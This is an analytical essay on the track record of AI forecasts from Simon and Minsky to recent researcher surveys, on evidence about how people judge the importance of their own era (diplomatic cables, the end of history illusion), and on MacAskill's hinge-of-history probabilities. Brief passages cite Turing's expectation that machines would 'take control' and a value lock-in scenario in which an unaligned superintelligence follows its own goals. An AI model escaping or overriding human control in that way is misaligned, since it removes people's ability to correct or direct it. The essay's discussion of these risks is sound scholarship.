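*Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) contains the field's most famous dated forecasts. Simon had read the paper to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The table begins with the paper's four predictions for the next ten years, followed by later forecasts from Simon and Minsky.

| Prediction | Expected by | What happened |
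|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, open since 1933, in 1996, but its importance is debatable |
| A computer writes music that critics value | 1967 | In 1997 an audience took a piece by David Cope's program for genuine Bach, but they were not critics |
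| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs | 1967 | This has not happened |
| Machines can do any work a man can do (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Plenty of physical work still needs people in 2026 |
| Machines cover nearly all of "intellect" (Minsky, 1967) | Mid-1990s, if a generation is 25 to 30 years | AI systems reached many of these areas only in the 2020s |

The chess prediction is the easiest to judge. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, a page in an anonymous collection of AI predictions, gives the exact wording, which made an exception if "the rules bar it from competition". Computers took about forty years instead of ten. McCarthy and other optimists were closer. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet them that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet, then lost to a program in 1989.

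When a computer became the best chess player, it mattered less than the founders of AI had expected. Some of them had believed that whoever understood great chess would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue won largely by examining about 200 million positions a second, and it could only play chess.

Simon forecast in 1960 that machines would do "any work that a man can do." People often date the forecast to 1965, when he reprinted it, which makes its deadline five years too late. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant machines with full human intelligence. In the same passage, Simon wrote that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs.

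This defence only partly works. Comparative advantage concerns relative cost, so people could keep some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. Simon was still predicting that machines would be able to do them all, and he was wrong. But his list of the jobs that people would keep was good. He put first those that need "flexible manipulation of those parts of the environment that are relatively rough", and such physical work has been among the slowest to automate.

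In 1961 Minsky, then 33, said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was more confident, and was "convinced" that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. He died in 2016, before machines had surpassed people in general intelligence.

Minsky may never have made the forecast for which he is most often quoted. In November 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. The article is unreliable. Darrach misspelled the name of its main subject, a robot, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that the robot could explore the Moon for months, when it could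 barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that at the time he had really agreed with McCarthy's joke that AI would take "from four to four hundred years". But Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing the joke before 1981, and what Minsky published in 1967 was much more confident than that. The *Life* quotation should not count as evidence of what Minsky believed, but even without it he was not a cautious forecaster.

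### Sceptics at the time

Some experts disagreed with these forecasts when Simon and Minsky made them. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, thought in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which components worked in groups and no single component had a simple job. This is a fair description of the neural networks behind modern AI. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future" and might never arrive.

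At the 1961 discussion where Shannon spoke, Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Machines that read print were ordinary office equipment by the time Pierce died in 2002.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial criticism, a 1965 report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the programs of the day did well on simplified problems and then stalled, because people do not think by following explicit rules. Muehlhauser judges him largely correct for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus often wrote as if his objections applied to every digital computer, when they applied only to computers programmed in a certain way. Computers that learn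 from examples have since done much of what he thought computers could not do.

A 1972 survey suggests that the famous optimists were not typical. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. About three-quarters therefore expected to wait until at least 1992.

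### The Lighthill report and the funding cuts

The early programs mostly worked by searching through possibilities, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves. Looking two moves ahead, one for each side, means considering about 1,200 positions, while looking six ahead means considering about 1.8 billion. A program that handled a toy problem well could therefore be useless on a real one.

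The mathematician James Lighthill made this "combinatorial explosion" central to his 1973 report for the British government's science funders. He concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. The United States government had already cancelled its support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and its defence research agency, DARPA, reduced its AI funding at about the time of Lighthill's report.

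These cuts became known as the first "AI winter", yet the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whose history of the field Muehlhauser cites, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Companies were buying expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists to one narrow task. One configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

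That boom produced very few forecasts of human-level AI. The largest collection of such forecasts has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, near the peak of the boom, to warn colleagues against exaggeration. Many AI experts had learned from the first failure and stopped giving dates, so it is not true that experts have promised a thinking machine within twenty years in every decade since the 1950s.

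### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, gave a reason why the arrival of thinking machines would matter more than any other invention. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued as follows:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
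2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

People who quote the passage often leave out a condition in its last step, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints in full. The conclusion holds only if the machine is "docile enough" to tell people how to control it. Turing had already raised the danger in 1951, when he said he expected machines to "take control" at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

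The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow almost directly from the definition, but the explosion in the fourth step is a further claim. Suppose each machine designs a successor 50% more capable than itself. The tenth successor is then about 58 times as capable as the first machine. If improvements instead become harder to find, so that the first successor is 50% better, the next 25%, the next 12.5%, and so on, no successor will ever be more than about 2.4 times as capable as the first machine. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but in this passage he gives no reason to expect the first pattern rather than the second. He also doesn't say how long each round would take if new designs needed slow experiments or new factories.

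If the explosion does happen, a claim that thinking machines are near also means that the present era is decisive. A computer chess champion in 1967 would have changed chess, but whoever builds the first ultraintelligent machine may be the last people to decide what technology does, and later generations would have to live with whatever control they had arranged. This also assumes that the builders can affect how the machine's successors behave and that the effects last. Good's condition that the machine be docile concerns the first assumption, which is now the problem of alignment.

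Good's view of urgency was almost the opposite of that held by most people who now use his argument. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In 1998, he wrote in autobiographical notes that he suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

I. J. Good's dates kept changing. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, if anyone built one within a century. In 1962 he guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. In his 1965 paper he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before 2000, and in 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years. All of these dates were too early, but he looks right about the design, since he expected the machine to use "vast artificial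 neural circuitry".

### Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted a new date for Good's intelligence explosion and popularised the name "singularity" for it. He wrote that "within thirty years" people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AGIRecord marks this as wrong because 2023 passed without either. That seems fair for the thirty-year figure, but Vinge also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

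Other forecasters took their dates from the falling price of computing. They estimated how many calculations a brain performs per second, then projected when a computer that fast would become affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this approach in 1988 to predict "humanlike abilities by around 2010". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, put human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

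The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. Moravec used about 10¹³ calculations per second and Kurzweil about 10¹⁶. That thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, which moves the date by 15 years if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. This would account for most of the gap between Moravec's 2010 and Kurzweil's 2029. The method also assumes that somebody will know how to program the machine. Computers reached Moravec's speed on schedule, but without humanlike abilities. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit worried about dangerous AI, rejected the method. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem needing new insight, a view similar to the Dartmouth proposal's.

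Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 looked reckless to many people in 2005, and now looks less so. In the test, a judge exchanges text with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted in 1950 that by 2000 machines would fool about 30% of judges after five minutes. In an experiment published in 2025, judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has also bet that a machine will pass a harder version of the test, with hours of conversation, by 2029.

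### What the collected forecasts have in common

A few famous quotations cannot show how accurate forecasters have been in general. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, usually by taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

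Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasts of AI clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead. That range included 21 of the 62 forecasts they labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 others. The 15 forecasts that had already failed were spread in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that recent forecasts probably shared the errors of the old ones. They also explained why experts might do badly at this task. People develop good judgement when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who predicts AI in twenty years gets no such feedback.

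They also tested a popular joke, the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. They could estimate the forecaster's likely date of death for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those had AI arriving within five years of it, before or after. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that age and the predicted wait for AI were almost uncorrelated, at −0.017. The forecasters' hope of being saved therefore does not seem to explain the dates they chose.

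One of the paper's main results was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the database had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared as both expert and non-expert, and the "expert" group included Darrach, the journalist who published the quotation that Minsky denied. Armstrong agreed about the error and re-sorted the forecasts. Among researchers working specifically on human-level AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 47% for futurists.

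The cluster remains after this correction, but the database still over-represents optimists. Armstrong noted in the blog post *AI timeline predictions* that before the 1990s, sceptics tended to call AI impossible, so they gave no date to record. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 forecasts, finds that people who volunteer a date in public predict AI about a decade sooner than similar people who answer surveys. Muehlhauser adds that about 70% of the forecasts come from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

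Even a fair sample would be hard to interpret. Someone who always predicts thinking machines "in twenty years" is wrong every year until twenty years before they arrive, and then right. The cluster of such forecasts is good evidence that they contain little information about the date, but much weaker evidence that AI is far away. Armstrong and Sotala recommended greater uncertainty rather than later dates.

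### Milestones that came sooner than forecast

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those concerned how well AI would do on particular tests, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results.

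| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics competition for school students, in July 2025. Both groups of forecasters expected much more progress than there was on green hydrogen and on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

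A Bayes factor measures how strongly these results favour the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters'. The olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on the specialists' forecast. Multiplying the ratios for all four tests gives about 65, but that treats the tests as independent, when unexpectedly fast progress in language models drove all four results. The true factor is probably much closer to 4 than to 65. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a simple rule that extended current trends. Those who did well on the short-run questions had no distinctive view about the risk of extinction.

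Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. Respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the figures for 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives the one for 2019, which is based on a slightly looser definition of that milestone.

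| Year of survey | Date with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The date hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in a single year. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys. A sceptic could fairly point out that the 2023 answer falls 16 to 25 years ahead, the same range where Armstrong and Sotala found so many earlier forecasts.

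These averages are fragile. In 2019, researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. In 2023, other respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and their answer was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so a gap of almost seventy years suggests many researchers had no settled view. Both dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey, however, so the shift toward earlier dates depends less on the wording than the dates themselves do.

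### Early and late in the same survey

While some recent forecasts predicted AI progress too late, others may have predicted it too early. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a 2021 analysis that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected AI to improve faster than it did. In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A reader who weighed the evidence in a discussion of *2025 in AI predictions* concluded that he was probably wrong. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026*, well-known forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI closer in 2023 and 2024, mostly further away in 2025, and closer again in early 2026.

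Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 survey's predictions with what had happened by 2023, and shows that some dates were too early and others too late. Researchers expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, which robots still could not do in 2023. Moving every date later, as the failures of the 1960s might suggest, would have improved the laundry forecast but made the programming forecast worse.

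Armstrong and Sotala had argued in 2012 that such errors arise partly because some breakthroughs need a new idea rather than a known amount of work, and it is very hard to predict when a new idea will come. Mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem, even though they know exactly what they have to prove. Someone forecasting AI may not know which ideas are still missing.

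## How well people judge the importance of their own time

Whether a present event is historic depends on what follows, so judging it takes longer than checking a dated forecast, which anyone can do when the date arrives. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can make that judgement with certainty at the time, however much they know.

### Danto's ideal chronicler

Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens, even in other people's minds, and records it instantly. On 23 May 1618 this chronicler would have recorded that Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a castle window. But the chronicler could not have written "The Thirty Years War began today", because that depended on the next thirty years. Danto called this a narrative sentence, one that describes an event by referring to a later one. He also gave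 the example of Isaac Newton's birth, which the chronicler could have recorded only as the birth of an ordinary baby. Historians use narrative sentences constantly.

The paper *What did Danto show?* questions how much follows from this and distinguishes two obstacles. Sometimes the outcome is not yet settled, as with the length of the war in 1618. At other times the facts already exist, but nobody has the idea needed to recognise them. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours searching a Welsh valley for fossils without noticing the scratched rocks and heaps of debris that a glacier had left around them. The paper concludes that both obstacles occur throughout science and matter little in practice, since researchers know that open questions have to wait.

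People who call their own era decisive do so without waiting for later events, so Danto's argument matters more for them. A hinge claim is a narrative sentence about later events that have not happened yet, so nobody can be certain of it, but people can still give it a probability. Someone who understood the alliances of 1618 could have given reasonable odds on a long war. How well people set such odds is an empirical question.

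In 1974 the sociologist Jib Fowles coined the word "chronocentrism" for the belief that "one's own times are paramount". To measure how strong this bias is, researchers need many judgements that people made at the time, and a later verdict on each.

### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi and colleagues (2019) found something close to this in US State Department archives. They used 1,952,029 cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979, most of which concerned routine matters such as travel schedules and embassy parties. Decades later, government historians chose 1,723 of the cables, fewer than one in a thousand, for the official published record of American foreign policy.

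The diplomats had not rated their cables for historical importance, so the researchers inferred a rating from each cable's labels, which showed how secret and urgent the cable was and who should read it. "Cherokee", for example, marked a cable for the president or the secretary of state. After reading hundreds of cables, the researchers picked 22 such features, gave each a positive or negative weight, and scored each cable by adding up the weights of its features.

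They tested the score on the 321,654 cables from 1979, of which historians had chosen 168. The researchers flagged every cable above a threshold set to best balance precision (the share of flagged cables that historians later chose) and recall (the share of chosen cables that were flagged). Of the 770 cables flagged, historians had chosen 17.

precision = 17 ÷ (17 + 753) = 2.2%

recall = 17 ÷ 168 = 10%

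About 98% of the cables that looked important at the time did not enter the historical record, and the score missed nine-tenths of the 168 that did. But a cable picked at random had only a 0.05% chance of being among those 168, so a flagged cable was about 42 times as likely to prove historic. The people who wrote the cables were usually wrong about which ones would matter, but they did far better than chance.

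A flag appeared on 10% of the chosen cables and 0.23% of the rest, so it was strong evidence that a cable was among those chosen, with a Bayes factor of about 43. But as with a test for a very rare disease, the prior odds were so low (1 to 1,914) that the odds for a flagged cable were still only about 1 to 44.

Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019) stressed that the highest-scoring cables were only four percentage points more likely to enter the record than the lowest-scoring ones. But that is a large difference, because the average cable's chance was less than a tenth of a percentage point.

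To imitate Danto's chronicler, the researchers also trained a machine-learning model on the full text and labels of the cables from 1973 to 1978, then had it pick out the historic ones from 1979.

| Method | Cables flagged | Chosen by historians | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the diplomats' labels | 770 | 17 | 2.2% | 10% |
| Trained model | 200 | 27 | 13.5% | 16% |

The model did better, but it had learned from choices that historians made decades after 1979, which no diplomat could have done. It still missed 141 of the 168 cables. Among the historians' choices that it ranked lowest was a cable about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. The cable's author treated it as an administrative matter and did not classify it as secret. Scholars now see it as part of the history of gay rights. This fits Danto's argument well, because the cable became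 important through later changes.

The 2% figure probably understates how well the diplomats judged importance. Eight of the ten cables with the highest scores concerned the biggest events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and the second treaty limiting nuclear missiles. The diplomats had recognised those events, but historians needed only a few cables about each. Risi, Sharma and their colleagues read all 200 cables that the trained model had flagged and found that 83 of its 173 errors dealt with the same subjects as the cables it had flagged correctly. Counting those 83 as correct would raise the model's precision from 13.5% to 55%. They did not report a similar check for the diplomats' labels.

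The labels are also an imperfect record of what the diplomats believed, because diplomats marked cables secret so that colleagues would handle them carefully. Gossip about a foreign leader can be secret without being important. Connelly told Scientific American that he thinks there is "a kind of narcissism of the present", and it is consistent with this that false alarms outnumbered misses by 753 to 151. But that ratio depends partly on the threshold, since a stricter one would have produced fewer false alarms and more misses.

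The historians' choices may be wrong too. In the same article the sociologist Emily Erikson, who was not involved, pointed out that the choices rested on a few people's subjective judgement. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, write that historians seldom test their own judgement by making explicit predictions about evidence not yet discovered.

A cable can also interest historians of the 1970s without affecting the distant future. The diplomats showed some ability to spot what would matter a few decades later, but nobody has comparable data on whether people can spot what will matter in a thousand years, which is closer to what a hinge claim requires.

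### The "end of history illusion"

Psychologists have studied a related judgement, which is how much people expect to change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all of them through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the main study, 7,519 people filled in a short personality questionnaire. The researchers then randomly assigned them to answer it again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time.

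"The End of History Illusion" (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) compared how much people expected their personalities to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten. For example, it compared the change 18-year-olds expected by 28 with the change 28-year-olds remembered since 18. At every age, people expected less change than the older group remembered. Further studies in the paper found the same gap for values and for preferences such as favourite food, music and best friend.

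In a smaller study of 170 people, those who imagined seeing their current favourite band in ten years' time would pay $129 on average, while those who imagined seeing their favourite band from ten years ago would pay $80. Quoidbach and colleagues concluded that people treat the present as "a watershed moment" at which they have finally become themselves.

The main weakness is that nobody followed these people for ten years, so the older groups might have remembered more change than happened. To check, the researchers used an American survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two sets of answers, where 1 means no change, was 0.52 for the American survey, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. Remembered change was therefore close to the measured change, while people predicted too little. Jarrett (2013),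 in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that the surveys used different personality tests, and thinks the concert study was unfair because people know how their old favourite band turned out.

Someone can also expect to change without knowing how. According to the science writer David Berreby, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised this objection to the questions about preferences. If a person thinks each of five favourites has a 30% chance of changing, the best single answer for each is "the same", yet the person expects 1.5 changes and has an 83% chance of at least one. The objection seems to have some merit. The researchers had reduced a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", to two categories. On the full scale the effect was still statistically significant, but only about a third as large. But the gap appeared again when the researchers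 asked 1,163 people simply how much they had changed or would change "as a person".

*Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019), a study that led to a dispute, used data that followed 2,390 Americans over time. They had predicted how satisfied they would be with their lives in ten years. About 38% correctly predicted the amount of change, 26% expected too much change and 36% too little. Harris and Busseri stressed that most people were accurate or expected too much change.

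Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the same survey and found that people underestimated the change by about 0.15 of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. They noted that a population's average can stay steady while each person's satisfaction changes. Harris and Busseri replied in *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’* (2020). Both sides' figures can be correct, because more people expected too little change than too much, but neither group was a majority. The illusion appears to be real but small for life satisfaction.

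It is less clear that any of this applies to beliefs about history. Jarrett asked whether the bias extends to other people or to culture in general. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, partly answer this. They asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over an average person's life, and the respondents thought personality changed less than almost anything else on the list. Records of 166,971 people in four countries show that it changes about as much as income or self-esteem, and often more. So people underestimate change in others too, but the mistake seems to be specific to personality. The illusion may also depend on culture. *We think we’ve changed more in the past than we will change* (Young, 2021) reports research by Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura in which Americans seemed especially prone to it.

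The illusion also does not explain most claims about AI, because people in these experiments expected too little change, as Jolly and Michelson did in physics. Someone who thinks AI will transform the world within ten years expects a lot of change. The illusion best fits predictions of value lock-in, because people who make them expect values that have always changed to stop changing soon.

### How many people expect the end

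In April 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed 10,156 American adults and found that 39% believed humanity was "living in the end times". Only 10% thought that Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime, so many of the 39% do not expect to live to see the end.

Matthew Billet and colleagues asked a more direct question in a study published in 2026. UC Irvine, where Billet works, reports that about a third of 1,409 Americans agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. That is far more than the 10% in the Pew survey, probably because the world could end in ways that don't involve Jesus. UBC's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that the whole project surveyed more than 3,400 people in the United States and Canada, who thought about the end in several different ways.

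These figures limit how strong the feeling can be as evidence. Suppose a third of people expect the end in a typical generation that turns out not to be the last. Even if everyone in the true last generation expected it, one person's expectation would have a Bayes factor of only 3. A diplomat's labels had a factor of about 43, mainly because high scores were rare, while an expectation shared by a third of people is too common to be such strong evidence.

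The calculation assumes that the present share is typical, but nobody surveyed earlier centuries. The belief is not new, though. Tens of thousands of Americans who followed the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. The surveys also cover the general public, so they do not measure how readily specialists in AI or nuclear weapons call the present decisive.

Billet suggested to the broadcaster DW that such beliefs help people cope. People who think they have a part to play, and that a utopia will follow, can face threats that distress others. That would help explain why these beliefs last whether or not the threats are real.

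### Promises that attract money and recruits

Sociologists have studied what claims about the future do for the people who make them. In his 1993 study *Promising Technology*, the Dutch researcher Harro van Lente described a cycle that begins when engineers promise that a new technique will achieve something. If funders and companies accept the promise, they fund it and adopt it as a goal. The engineers then have to meet the goal, and competitors join in for fear of falling behind. By 2006 there was enough such research for van Lente and three colleagues to review it as "the sociology of expectations".

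A prediction can help bring about the outcome it describes, the reverse of a self-defeating warning. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The chip industry later set shared timetables based on his prediction, and suppliers developed their machines to meet them.

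Promises about AI attract money and people too. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal was a request for a grant. An AI company can raise more money if investors believe its product will transform the economy, and a safety organisation can recruit more easily if the next few years look decisive. But a company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if people think the dangers are remote.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed in his 1990 history of missile guidance that confidence also depends on how close people are to the work. The engineers who built the guidance systems knew a lot about the systems' uncertainties. Managers and users who were loyal to the programme but did not do the technical work trusted the systems most, and people who preferred other weapons trusted them least. If AI is similar, an investor's confidence may be weaker evidence than an engineer's.

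In *The Digital Sublime* (2004), the Canadian communication scholar Vincent Mosco described the myths that the Internet would bring the end of history, geography and politics. He found similar hopes in the early days of the telegraph, electricity, the telephone, radio and television. When the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic opened in 1858, enthusiasts said that old hostilities between nations could no longer survive. The cable stopped working within weeks. In 1912 the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi said that wireless would make war impossible, and the First World War began two years later.

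Mosco argued that new technologies have their greatest effects after the excitement fades and people take them for granted. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform factories and homes. The record he describes gives much more reason to doubt that a new medium will bring peace or abolish politics than to doubt that it will matter.

### What the cause of a belief can show

MacAskill cites such biases as one reason to distrust the feeling that the present is unusually influential. The feeling does prove little if people have it in every era. But explaining why people believe something is not evidence that it is false, so the probability that the present is unusually influential still depends on the other evidence, and may be high or low.

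Such explanations are also too easy to find. Critics can attribute the expectation that AI will change everything to chronocentrism or a need for funds, and the expectation that it will change very little to the end of history illusion or a wish to avoid regulation. At most one of these expectations is right, and the explanations do not show which.

In August 1939 Leo Szilard helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. The letter suggested finding money for the research, and the government's first grant was $6,000. Physicists who wanted funding had reason to exaggerate. But Szilard and Walter Zinn had already measured the neutrons that uranium releases when it splits, and found about two per fission. Other laboratories could repeat that measurement, whatever they thought of his motives.

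## The hinge of history as a hypothesis with a probability, 1984 to 2022

Philosophers have tried to give the hinge claim a probability, and their starting figures range from about one in twenty to one in a million trillion. They cannot measure an era's influence in a laboratory the way Szilard and Zinn measured neutrons.

Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who coined the phrase "hinge of history", offered little argument that we are living through it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history", and gave this as the reason the ethics of future generations matters so much. In *On What Matters* (2011) he added that the world had never changed so fast. He also wrote that if people act wisely for a few centuries, humanity will survive "its most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015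 talk at the Oxford Union he suggested that this might be the most critical period in the history of the universe, because it now seemed fairly likely that the observable universe contains no other intelligent beings. MacAskill, who collected these passages, found only one argument in them. Parfit expected the danger to fall once people had settled other planets, because a large asteroid could kill everyone on a single planet.

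Other writers gave fuller reasons, and these support two versions of the claim.

The astronomer Carl Sagan introduced the phrase "time of perils" in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). He imagined that on many planets a species discovers science and "in a flash" builds devices that can alter its world. Some civilisations limit their use and survive, while others perish. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defends at length the view that humanity is in such a period. Ord dates its start to the invention of nuclear weapons, when the risk of extinction from human activity first exceeded the risk from nature. He puts the natural risk at about one in 10,000 per century. He estimates a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century, with almost two-thirds of it coming from misaligned AI.

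**Value lock-in.** MacAskill associates this version with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their scenario, Good's intelligence explosion may take only days or weeks. The resulting superintelligence then decides the future, following people's preferences if they have aligned it and its own goals if they have not. In a podcast interview that Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, MacAskill pointed out that this story combines the claim that a very short period settles most of what will ever happen with the claim that this period is now. Someone could accept that such a period will come and still expect it in the year 3000.

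### Spending now or saving for later

MacAskill replaced Parfit's loose word "important" with a measure he called influentialness. This is the expected good that a unit of resources can do at a given time if someone spends it directly instead of investing it. He chose the measure because it bears on a decision. People who want to improve the long-run future can spend their money now, or they can invest it and leave it to successors who share their aims. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, 200 years multiplies a sum by

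1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000

If the return is one percentage point higher than the growth of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy also grows about sevenfold. Waiting two centuries costs little if civilisation may last for billions of years. Longtermists therefore have a reason to save, unless the present offers opportunities that later centuries will not. (The figure of 17,000 leaves out the chance that a war or a dishonest trustee takes the money first.)

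Knowledge matters as well as money. Suppose a donor today has a 60% chance of choosing a good project, and a successor who knows more has an 80% chance. If a good project is worth 1 unit and a bad one nothing, the same sum can be expected to do 0.6 units of good now or 0.8 later. The donor should pass the money on if less than a quarter of it would be lost before the successor could spend it.

Influentialness depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. Someone who knew in 1910 what Hitler would become, and could have talked him out of politics, would have been highly influential even if they kept quiet. Influentialness also varies between people living at the same time. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic cannot use the opportunities that a rich donor has.

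By this measure, the hinge claim is that the people now discussing it are among, for example, the million most influential of the astronomical number who will ever live. Parfit's claim was weaker because it covered the next few centuries. MacAskill strengthened it on purpose, because a donor today should still save if the best time to spend money is the year 2300.

### One in a million trillion

MacAskill based his starting probability on what Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, that people should reason as if they were picked at random from everyone who ever lives. For example, before looking at any evidence, a resident of Scotland should put the chance of being among Scotland's 100 funniest people at 100 in 5.4 million. The same reasoning applies to influence, given an estimate of how many people will ever live.

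Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. At a billion people per century, that makes 10¹⁶ people. If humanity also settled one star in every thousand in the Milky Way, with as many people around each, the total would be about 10²⁴, a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then

10⁶ ÷ 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion, about the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million.

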